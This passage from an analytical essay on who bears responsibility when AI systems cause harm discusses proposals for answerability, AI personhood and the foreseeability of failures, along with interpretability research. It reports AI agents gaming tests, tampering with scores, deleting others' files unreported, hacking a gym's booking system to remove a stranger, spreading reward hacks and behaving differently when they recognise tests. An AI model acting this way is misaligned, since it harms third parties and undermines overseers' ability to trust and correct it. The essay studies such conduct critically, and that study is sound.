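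Nobody has to use this power, though, so a responsibility gap may stay open. Kiener says that using it can be a duty when the harm is severe and no one else could meaningfully step in, and that employers can make it a condition of certain jobs. This rather weakens the case for a special power, because if the engineer already has a duty to step forward, the victim can already complain if she stays silent. Kiener also holds that people like the lorry driver are answerable even without fault. If that is right, a declaration mainly lets a victim know which of many answerable people will deal with her. That is still useful when a hundred people have contributed to one system.

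### Accepting responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens made the more drastic proposal that a sufficiently senior officer or politician accept blame and punishment in advance, as a "blank check", for whatever autonomous weapons did. Accepting this responsibility would be a condition of holding the post, and its prestige would be the compensation. They compare this to a patient who consents to an operation and so takes on some of its risks.

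Kiener's objection to this seems decisive. A commander who was at fault is to blame whether or not she signed anything, and her signature can't make blame fitting if she wasn't at fault. The analogy with the patient's consent doesn't help either, since a patient who suffers a known complication has lost a ground for complaint but hasn't become guilty of anything. The law can impose a penalty without fault, but a penalty for a massacre carries a stigma that a commander who took every care doesn't deserve.

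In *A Moral Bind?* (2023), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard argue that armed forces may use autonomous weapons only if someone accepts responsibility beforehand for actions that nobody could have predicted or intended. They call this a moral gambit, because the person hopes that nothing will go wrong but agrees to take the praise or blame for what happens. The responsibility must fall fairly on someone who played a key part, which takes more than rank, and that person must accept it as a judgement on their own character. They also think the gambit is permissible only for weapons that aren't meant to kill.

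This limit depends on the weapon's purpose, so it makes the bet smaller but doesn't rule out the worst outcome. An officer who accepts responsibility for a robot built to disable vehicles may still have to answer for a driver's death. The gambit also has the same problem as the blank cheque. Suppose two officers deploy identical robots after identical tests, and only one robot injures a bystander. If deploying them was reckless, both officers are to blame for the risk they took. If it was reasonable, blaming the unlucky officer is like blaming the lorry driver.

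Accepting responsibility in advance makes more sense as a promise to answer for what happens. An officer who knows she will have to face the families has good reason to ask about the tests before she signs, and to refuse if the answers are poor. The families would also know from the start whom to ask.

### Assigning obligations to the machine

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving some of the obligations to the AI system itself, without claiming to have found that such systems are conscious or rational. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that communities confer for practical purposes and can divide. So an AI agent might be able to make contracts and face penalties without having a vote or a claim to welfare.

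Leibo and colleagues take maritime law as their model. A ship can do enormous damage while its owner hides behind shell companies in another country, so courts allow claimants to sue the ship, which doesn't require anyone to believe that it has a mind. If nobody defends the ship and pays, the court can have it sold. Leibo and colleagues imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, there is no owner to sue, but a court could seize the agent's money or shut down its software.

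They argue that requiring every agent to have a human sponsor wouldn't solve this, because sponsors die, disappear or hide. They suggest that agents should register and hold funds or insurance. They take the idea of a fund from the Roman *peculium*, money that a master set aside for a slave to trade with, which also capped what the master could lose.

That cap is the main reason to worry that the scheme would shield owners. Suppose an owner gives a trading agent a fund of $50,000, earns $100,000 from it, and the agent then causes losses of $400,000. The victims recover an eighth of what they lost, while the owner loses the fund but is still $50,000 ahead. A regulator could require a larger fund or full insurance, but then the owner's or insurer's money protects the victims, and calling the agent a person adds little.

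The comparison with ships also fails because arresting a ship hurts its owner only if the ship is expensive to replace, whereas anyone can copy an agent. Leibo and colleagues recognise that a penalised agent could come back as a clone with new credentials, much as a failed company reopens under another name. They propose making an agent's registration valuable and hard to replace, and recording which agent created which. They also assume that the companies supplying the underlying models already behave as they should. This leaves out the company that shaped the agent's dispositions, and most of the group work for one such company, Google DeepMind.

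The proposal is strongest for agents with no owner, because victims would otherwise collect nothing. Even then, it provides liability without answerability, since a court can take the agent's money but can't give the victim anyone who understands why an apology is due.

### Gaps that might be welcome

All these proposals aim to fill responsibility gaps. Königs doubts that gaps would do much harm, and the philosopher John Danaher argues that some are good. Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients who will die without it. However carefully the doctor chooses whom to save, letting the other die won't feel acceptable. Danaher says people cope with such tragic choices by pretending they aren't tragic, handing them to someone else, or making them and living with the consequences. Handing the choice to another person only moves the burden, but handing it to a machine could remove it,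 provided people accept that nobody will then bear full responsibility.

Somebody still has to decide what the machine should prioritize, such as the chance of survival, the years of life at stake or the time spent waiting. That person makes the tragic choice in the form of a general rule. Danaher can fairly answer that choosing a rule for unknown patients is much easier to bear than choosing between two people in adjacent beds. But hospitals can get most of that relief from a written triage policy, without AI. People should also remain answerable for the choice, since the family of the patient who died can still expect someone to explain the rule.

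His argument covers only choices in which every option involves a serious moral loss, so a company cannot rely on it when its product caused a harm that nobody had to choose.

### The nearest human

People may blame someone even where Danaher would like them to leave a responsibility gap. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found that after accidents with highly automated systems, blame tends to land on the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. She calls that person a "moral crumple zone". Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside, a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers at the operator's expense.

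One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts stressed the operators' errors. Another case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and left the pilots in a situation they had rarely practised handling manually. The operators and pilots did make mistakes. Still, the accidents show that people sometimes misplace blame in this way and how a system's design can lead them to do so, though a handful of well-known cases can't show how often it happens.

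Under Kiener's proposal, the user or operator will often be expected to step forward, because closeness to the harm is one of the two things that make a person's declaration of responsibility valuable. Kiener limits this responsibility to answerability, but a grieving family or a newspaper may not distinguish that from other kinds of responsibility, and a nurse who says "I take responsibility" may lose her job. The other thing that makes a declaration valuable, the importance of the person's contribution, should therefore carry more weight. Goetze focuses on the people who built the system, though a junior programmer may have had no more say over its release than the nurse had.

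Champagne and Tonkens avoid the problem better than one might expect, because they insist that the person who takes responsibility have high standing. The danger is that an army would have a general sign at first and later let a lieutenant do it. With AI personhood, the machine itself becomes the crumple zone and absorbs the blame. This spares the operator, which is a real advantage, but it protects the makers just as well. The responsibility gap that Danaher welcomes may not stay open, because if the hospital announces that no one decided, the relatives may well blame the doctor who switched off the ventilator.

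### The fitness class without the warning

If the agent in the Australian case had removed a stranger before its user had any warning, the user would have been in the lorry driver's position, though the harm would have been much smaller.

According to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* (2026), the user said "I didn't beat myself up about it," though he took the incident as a warning to use the agent responsibly. That seems about the right amount of agent-regret when only a place on a waiting list was at stake. He asked the agent to restore the other customer and, as the Australian technology magazine Information Age reports, later had it write and send an email about the flaw to the software provider. The user, Bird, writes in *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical* that he had to tell the agent to write the email.

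On Kiener's view, Bird could have gone further and made himself answerable to the person who lost the place. The email to the software company helped to prevent a repetition, but no published account mentions a message to the other customer. Bird may not have known who it was, but the gym could have passed on an apology, and its staff could presumably have restored the place when the agent could not. Being answerable would also have required him to say what he would do differently. He writes that the broad permissions he gave the agent are still worth granting and that people should be honest about the trade-off. That is candid, but the loss fell on a stranger who got none of the convenience.

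OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, could also take responsibility, since his software turned the model's text into actions. He told Information Age that the case was "pretty fun", that similar software could have done the same, and that the leading laboratories' latest models would usually refuse. He partly explained what happened, but mostly pointed to other people's products.

Under the scheme of Leibo and colleagues, the agent might have had a registration and a small deposit. The gym could have claimed on the deposit, and a registrar could have removed the agent from the register. The other customer would have received a few dollars at most, and the user could have set up a replacement with the same model and permissions unless the registrar also barred him. Since everyone knows who was running this agent, its personhood would mainly have given the user something else to blame.

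He was also the nearest human. Engadget asks how he could have been more responsible, given that companies so often advertise agents as a way to book things. ASD recommends that a person review, approve and monitor what an agent does, particularly when it may affect other users. Such oversight would have given him real control only if the agent had asked him plainly whether to remove another customer. If it had asked him to approve every technical step, he would probably have clicked "yes" each time, and the log would have shown that he authorised the removal.

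## How far developers can predict what a trained system will do

When a company says that nobody could have predicted what its AI system did, it may mean any of three things:

- nobody could have predicted this particular output, such as the cancellation of this customer's place on this day;
- nobody could have predicted how often outputs of this kind would occur;
- nobody could have foreseen this kind of output at all.

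A hospital manager can't predict which patient will fall out of bed tonight, but she may know from the records that about two a month do, and she knows even without records that patients sometimes fall. Matthias's argument that manufacturers aren't responsible for what learning machines do relies on their being unable to predict the particular event. He therefore has to show that knowing the rate makes no difference to responsibility, which he tries to do in a footnote.

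### Dice, vaccines and brakes

Matthias's example of such a rate is that 97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He says this is "not a guarantee against errors of the machine" and therefore doesn't help settle who is responsible.

Developers' predictions of what a trained system will do are not guarantees, but people can be responsible for an outcome without having been certain of it. Suppose a man rolls a fair die and has arranged for a stranger to get an electric shock whenever it lands on six. He can't predict any single roll, but over 30 rolls the chance of at least one shock is 1 − (5/6)^30, or about 99.6%. Nobody would excuse him for not knowing which roll would cause a shock.

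Roughly one vaccine dose in a million causes a severe allergic reaction, so a health service that gives ten million doses can expect about ten reactions but can't tell which patients will have them. People don't usually blame the service for these reactions. It is blameless because vaccination prevents far more harm than it causes, patients agree to it, and nurses, knowing the rate, keep adrenaline at hand. The case seems to support Matthias, but not knowing who would react can't be what excuses the service, since the man with the die was just as ignorant about his rolls. A nurse who threw the adrenaline away would be to blame if a patient died for lack of it, even though she couldn't have said which patient would need it.

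Brakes are a closer comparison to AI because the manufacturer can lower the failure rate. Suppose a company sells a million cars and learns that the brakes fail in one of every 20,000 each year, or about 50 cars a year. If a $10 part would prevent most of these failures and the company does nothing, it is to blame for the crashes, even though it could not have predicted any one of them.

Matthias himself relies on statistics when he approves of the lung-cancer program's bias towards false alarms, and when he says society accepts a risky technology because it assumes the benefits outweigh the risks. Both judgements require some idea of how often things go wrong.

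His elevator figure is a poor example of useful statistical knowledge, though. It doesn't show how long people wait in the other 3% of elevators, which might be a few seconds longer or half an hour. To judge the risk to the executive on the 34th floor, the manufacturer would need to know how often anyone waits longer than, say, ten minutes.

### A cheating rate of 0.8%

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing rates for specific kinds of bad behaviour by AI agents. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that cheating here covers tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in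 storage that several teams shared, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. If every run has this chance of cheating and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one case in 500 runs is

1 − (1 − 0.008)^500 = 1 − 0.992^500 ≈ 0.98

A company that runs the agent 500 times should expect about four cases, and about 96% of such batches would contain between one and eight. OpenAI can't predict which runs will produce a case, only that at least one almost certainly will. A case becomes more likely than not after nine runs of Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which had a rate of 8.0%, compared with 87 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra.

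Faisal reports a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such large differences on the same tests suggest that developers can influence the rate a good deal. A developer who can't prevent a particular act of cheating may still be able to make cheating ten times rarer, and Matthias's argument leaves out this kind of control.

The 98% figure is less certain than the arithmetic makes it look. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario only five times. Even with 500 runs in total, four cases of cheating would be compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 2%. At 0.2%, the chance of at least one case in the next 500 runs would be about 63%.

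The average may also hide large differences between tasks. Suppose the agent cheated in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, which would also give an average of 0.8%. A company whose work resembled that scenario could expect about 100 cases in 500 runs, while one whose work resembled any of the others could expect none.

Runs are not always independent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models to study reward hacking, which means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a teammate's cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. If agents can read each other's work, a developer who expects four scattered cases may get none for weeks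 and then dozens at once. The number of cases is then harder to forecast, but anyone who sets up such a network has reason to expect cheating to spread.

### From designed tests to real use

A test for cheating has to give the agent an opportunity to cheat. Many everyday tasks offer none, so an agent may cheat less often in ordinary use than in the test.

The model may also cheat more often in ordinary use than in tests. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026), published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as people intend) and 36 tests of capability. It found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two apart, often because the environment looks fake or the task looks like a trap. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured rate of cheating will be too low.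 The ability to recognise a test doesn't show how much a model changes its behaviour in response, but it is a good reason not to treat 0.8% as the rate in ordinary use.

Researchers can also miss cheating that occurs in a test. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to search the records of agents' reasoning and actions for cheating. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gives estimates of 0.3%, 3.4% and 37.1% for cheating on cybersecurity tests. The lowest is a share of all logs and the other two are shares of successful attempts, so they aren't all directly comparable, but a developer who had seen only the lowest would have been badly prepared for the highest.

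User reports describe behaviour outside artificial tests, but they don't show how often systems misbehave. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. A language model classed 237 of them as involving unauthorised access. It rated the harm as negligible in about 41% of all the reports and severe in about 3%. Nobody knows how many uneventful runs there were for each report, and people are more likely to report failures than successes, so the collection is more useful as a list of the kinds of things that can go wrong.

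Most tests also involve low stakes. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the view that cheating on such tasks is a warning about settings where more is at stake. Some evidence supports this view. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) says Anthropic's research showed that models that had learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour. But Libert and colleagues' experiments showed that the stakes can strongly affect what a model chooses. The cheating rate on low-stakes tasks could therefore be higher or lower than the rate on serious ones, and a developer who wants to know has to test both.

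### Right once and right every time

Developers can also measure how often a model makes ordinary mistakes. They often report how frequently it gets a question right on a single try, which can make it look more dependable than it is. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured consistency as well in *Humanity's First Exam*. They gave 18 models 544 questions that are easy for most people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original and three close variants, and each model answered every question six times.

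If a model gets a question right c times out of six, its single-try accuracy is c/6. The chance that four tries picked from the six are all correct is

C(c,4) / C(6,4)

where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four things from c. With five correct answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but the chance of four correct tries is only 5/15, or 33%. Kelly and colleagues multiply the results for the four questions in a family to get the chance that all 16 tries succeed.

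The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped from 91.2% to 63.0%. Across all the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got right only some of the time.

Developers can't work out a particular output by reading a model's weights, but they can often predict it by running the model on the same input beforehand. If the model gets a question right only some of the time, these runs show the odds but not whether the next answer will be right. GPT-6.2 Astra was more consistent than that. It had a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four tries right and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right, so when it got a question wrong, a developer could usually predict that it would get it wrong again.

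Developers can't test every input, and a good result on one question is a weak guide to the next. In one family of four spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models failed 78 of 108 tries on that variant, but only 11 tries on the other three questions combined. Human reviewers had checked that all four required the same logic. A developer who had tested only the other three would have had little reason to expect so many failures on the fourth.

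Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so these percentages don't estimate how often models make mistakes in everyday use. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering the original question in each family correctly 90.8% of the time.

### Forecasting a failure that no test has shown

A system can pass every test and still fail many times in use. If a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 0.3%, since a system with that rate has about a 5% chance (0.997^1000) of passing them all. Over a million uses, that rate would produce about 3,000 failures.

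Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to get more information out of a small test. For each query, they estimate the probability that the model will respond with the unwanted behaviour, even if it didn't do so on the first try. They call this the elicitation probability. If users send n queries with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and the model answers each once, the chance of at least one unwanted output is

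1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The calculation for GPT-6.2 Astra is the special case in which every probability is 0.008. If 100,000 queries each have a one in 100,000 chance of producing an unwanted output, the chance of at least one such output is about 63%. A test of 1,000 of these queries would produce no unwanted outputs 99% of the time.

Real queries vary much more than this, and a few dangerous ones often carry most of the risk. A small test will probably miss them. But Jones and colleagues found that the worst queries tend to get worse at a regular pace as the number of queries grows. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. For large n, their method assumes that

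−ln Q(n) = A × n^(−k)

The developer finds the constants A and k by fitting a line to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test. The formula implies that each tenfold increase in n shrinks −ln Q(n) by the same factor.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, one query in 100 has at least a 0.1% probability of eliciting a given behaviour, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1% probability. If Q is this probability, −ln Q falls from about 6.9 to 4.6, a factor of 1.5, when queries become ten times rarer. If the same pattern continues, −ln Q will be about 3.07 for one query in 10,000 and 2.05 for one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 4.6% and 13%. So a developer who has seen nothing worse than a 1% chance can forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries will produce the behaviour about one time in eight.

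Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. That margin is wide, but narrow enough to distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand risk. Their forecasts for the single worst query were too low 34% of the time, and underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The method also worked fairly well for choices such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, but they tested these only with multiple-choice questions, which may not reflect what a model does in open-ended work.

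The forecasts assume that later queries come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users ask for new things or change their questions to get around a refusal. A developer also has to specify a behaviour before she can estimate its probability, so the method can forecast a failure she has never seen only if she has thought of it.

### When the past is a poor guide

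Developers often replace their models, and a new model may be able to do things the old one couldn't. Predicting the new model's behaviour from the old one's is therefore risky.

Pretraining loss is a model's average error at predicting text after the first stage of training, and its rate of improvement can change abruptly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the 13 models for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have missed most of the later improvement.

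OpenAI may have been less surprised by the jump than outsiders were. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that public information largely explains it. According to gw, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then combined two years of research in a model from around March 2026. If so, people at the company had good reason to expect a break in the trend, and the jump isn't strong evidence that developers can't foresee their own progress.

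Developers couldn't predict a model's conduct from its loss alone, even if they could forecast the loss perfectly. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but doesn't depend on the later training by reward, which shapes much of the model's conduct. The loss may not track capability closely either. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that the loss broke its trend while two indices of capability didn't because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. So a developer who knew the next model's loss exactly would still have to test the finished model to find out whether it would, for example, cancel a stranger's booking.

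The intrusion on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models under test in July 2026 may well have been as unexpected as OpenAI said. But InternetUA describes it as reward hacking, which developers had known about for years. In August, Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reported that agents had also taken unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation. By then, no developer could reasonably call this type of behaviour unforeseeable.

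### Which kind of ignorance is an excuse

Almost any event can look foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how it is described. Nobody could have predicted that AI agents would intrude on Hugging Face in July 2026, though anybody could have predicted that an AI agent would someday do some harm. That general prediction would not have helped anyone prevent the intrusion. People who hold developers responsible for foreseeable types of harm therefore need a way to decide how broadly to define those types.

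It is reasonable to describe an incident in the broadest terms that would still have let the developer identify a precaution. "An agent under test gets into someone else's systems" is specific enough, because limiting the agent's access is sensible whichever company's systems it might reach. In the fitness-class case, "an agent changes other people's bookings without asking" would have been enough to suggest a confirmation step, even to a developer who had never heard of the gym.

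A developer usually couldn't have predicted the particular output, at least for an input that nobody had tried. That alone doesn't excuse the developer, for the same reason that it doesn't excuse the man with the die.

Developers can estimate how often a particular model will produce a kind of output on a particular mix of tasks, but the estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten, or by more if people use the system in ways that the tests didn't cover. A developer who carefully measured a failure rate of 0.8% and then finds 2% in use has a fair excuse for not expecting the extra failures, but she still has to justify releasing a system that she expected to fail 0.8% of the time. That excuse isn't available to a developer who could have measured the rate and never did.

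Uncertainty about the failure rate can also be a reason to delay release. Suppose a company would accept one serious failure in 100,000 runs, and its best estimate is one in 200,000. If the true rate could be ten times that estimate, it could be one in 20,000, five times the company's limit. To meet its duty to limit risk, the company must then do more testing or strengthen its safeguards before release, even though its best estimate is within the limit.

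A developer has the best excuse if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the kind of output. This is hard to claim for agents that take shortcuts that harm other people, because Gray Swan tests for that and users have reported many examples. But it is sometimes true, as it was for developers who trained models on insecure code before Betley and colleagues published their experiments in 2025. They could hardly have foreseen that the models would begin giving malicious advice on unrelated subjects, though developers should now know to test for this.

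## What opacity hides, and what it does to responsibility

A developer may know that an agent cheats in 0.8% of runs but not why it cheats in those runs. The rate helps her decide whether to release the agent, but she can't use it to explain to someone why the agent deleted his file.

A system can be both predictable and opaque. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with a neural network that has fixed weights and no randomness. Anyone who knows that a form scored 38 yesterday can predict that it will score 38 tomorrow, but nobody can tell from the weights why the score is 38 rather than 60.

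A process can also be fully understood and still unpredictable. Pick a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Starting from 0.3, this gives 0.84, then about 0.54, then about 0.99. The rule is simple, but an error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step on average. Since 2^20 is about a million, an error of one millionth becomes about as large as the numbers themselves after about twenty steps. Someone who knows the starting number only to six decimal places can't predict the thirtieth number.

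### Secrecy, lack of training, and scale

In a 2016 paper on machine learning, Jenna Burrell described three reasons people may be unable to see how an algorithm reaches its results. In the loan case, the bank may keep its program secret from competitors and from applicants who might game it. The bank may publish the program, but the applicant may not have the training to read it. Or the bank's own engineers may be unable to follow the program, because of its scale and because it doesn't work in steps that people would use. Burrell's example of the third is a network that recognises handwritten digits. A person would look for a closed loop or a horizontal bar, but the network's intermediate steps need not correspond to such parts.

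The bank could end the secrecy by publishing the program, and an applicant who can't read it could ask an expert. But no one can make a large network readable just by deciding to. A company that replies "it's a black box" when someone asks for its test results is therefore using the limits of its engineers' knowledge to excuse its secrecy.

Philosophers often start from a definition of opacity that Paul Humphreys developed for computer simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2008). On his definition, a process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if she doesn't then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her to know them all. A sealed watch is opaque to its owner until a watchmaker shows him the parts. A language model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 100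 billion multiplications for each token, and a person checking one multiplication a second would need more than 3,000 years to check a single token.

It isn't clear which elements count as relevant, though. In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) points out that if the elements are large stages of a computation, scientists may well know them all, and if they are single additions, it is doubtful that each one matters. He proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro also argues, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that opacity comes in degrees.

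Beisbart also wrote about simulations, but his definition suits language models better than Humphreys's does. Someone could check every multiplication behind the cancelled gym booking, find them all correct, and still not know why the agent cancelled it. Under Beisbart's definition, research can also make a model less opaque without making it transparent.

### Tracing an answer through a network

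A single unit in a network usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers learn little by examining units one at a time. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, instead trained a second network to imitate parts of the first. They built the imitation from 30 million "features", few of which are active at once, and labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them. For each prompt, they added error terms to cover whatever the imitation missed, then drew a graph of which features had influenced which.

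The researchers gave the model the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to favour "Austin". The graph describes an imitation of the model, so the researchers tested this pathway in the original model by suppressing the Texas features and activating those for California. The original model then answered "Sacramento".

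This is good evidence that the model went through Texas to reach its answer. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those graphs captured a small fraction of what the model did. According to Anthropic's post about the work, *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, understanding the results took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is unclear whether current methods of this kind are enough to deal with the serious failures that behavioural methods handle badly.

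Newer imitations are still only partly readable. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on 100 prompts. In the best one, readable features supplied about 90% of the influence at a typical step, but only about 62% of the influence from prompt to answer passed entirely through readable features. The second figure is lower because the unreadable parts accumulate across steps. If each step is 90% readable, a five-step path is readable from end to end only about 59% of the time (0.9^5).

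### Words the model doesn't write

A quicker method, the Jacobian lens, looks for words that a model is disposed to use later, whether or not it ever writes them. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the calculation as

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here h is the list of numbers in the model's internal state at one layer, and J is a table of their average effects on the final layer, measured over a thousand prompts. If raising one number in h by 0.1 raised a final number by 0.2 on one prompt and by 0.4 on another, the effects would be 2 and 4, and their average, 3, would be the entry in J. Norm rescales the result, W turns it into a score for every word or piece of a word, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

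Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that when Claude had to state the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the lens readings although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. When the researchers removed all such patterns, the model still wrote fluently, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

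The method can also reveal misconduct. In a test before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to improve a system's performance score. The model edited the file containing the score instead, and "manipulation" appeared in the readings as it typed the false values.

However, these patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. So some of what the model does bypasses the patterns that the lens can read, and a developer who finds nothing alarming in them can't rule out that something alarming influenced the output.

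Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, obtain whole sentences. One copy of a model turns an internal state into a short description, and another tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards them for rebuilding it accurately. The measure of success is

1 − (error of the rebuilt state) / (error from always guessing the average state)

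averaged over many states. The method scored between 0.6 and 0.8. Some of the descriptions contain false details. For a text about a historical dynasty, for example, a description might name a king whom the text never mentions.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that successfully rebuilding a model's state from a description shows only that the description identifies the state, as a shelf mark identifies a book without describing its plot. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did test some descriptions in other ways. They changed a description of a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" and altered the model's state to match, which redirected the rhyme about half the time. This shows that the state affects the output. It is harder to show that a state amounts to, say, a belief that someone is testing the model, because a state that merely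 registers artificial-looking prompts would give the same results in many experiments.

### When written reasoning can be trusted

Many models write out their reasoning before answering, which anyone can read without special tools. But Chen and colleagues' experiments showed that models often don't mention a hint that changed their answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) collects similar results. It also describes models that make a mistake in the written steps and still reach the right answer, so the written steps can't be the whole explanation.

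*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question, its reasoning was still 96% as similar as when its answers agreed, and only the final attribution changed. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed with its answer.

A model's written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer. Most people don't need paper to add 2 and 3, so their answer doesn't depend on anything they write down, but most do need it to multiply two four-digit numbers. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites studies that found a similar difference in language models, along with one in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests whether a model relies on its written reasoning by planting errors in it and checking whether they carry through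 to what follows. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), how much the answer depends on the written steps has more to do with the problem's difficulty and the model's training than with the model's size.

A correct answer doesn't show that the stated reasons are the real ones. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that unfaithful final steps tended to go with uncertain answers (correlations from 0.33 to 0.80), but found no consistent link with whether the answers were correct. An investigator should therefore trust an agent's notes from a long, difficult task more than a paragraph attached to a one-word loan decision.

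### Opacity as an excuse

Kiener rejects the worry that no one meets the conditions for responsibility when an AI system is opaque. The worry arises because the best-performing systems tend to be the hardest to understand and control, and developers who can't explain what their system did might seem to lack the knowledge that blame requires.

But a person can know what an act may do to others without knowing how. A landlord who knows that a blocked flue can kill his tenants is to blame for leaving it blocked, even if he can't explain what carbon monoxide does to the blood. Similarly, a developer who knows that her agent sometimes deletes other people's files has enough knowledge to be blameworthy for giving it access to those files.

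Opacity is a better excuse when it hides the danger itself. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were at low risk and could be treated at home. One model consisted of readable rules, including one that said asthma lowers the risk of dying. Patients with asthma had died less often in the records because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate and had probably learned the same pattern, but nobody could have found it by reading the weights. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients.

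If a hospital had used the network, patients with asthma might have died at home. Tests on past records would not have revealed the problem, because the records were its source. A developer who had run those tests carefully would have a real excuse. It would be only partial, because she knew that she couldn't see what the network relied on, and that the records showed how patients fared after treatment, not how they would have fared without it.

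Opacity may be a better excuse for the person who acts on a system's recommendation. Kevin Baum and colleagues argued in 2022 that such a person needs an explanation of the recommendation to be responsible for her decision, focusing on cases where she disagrees with the system. Suppose a doctor sees no cancer on a scan, but the system's output is "cancer". Without an explanation, she can't tell whether the system detected something she missed or responded to an irrelevant mark on the image.

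She may still know how often each of them is right. If she is right in 80% of cases, the system is right in 90%, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that the system is right when they disagree is

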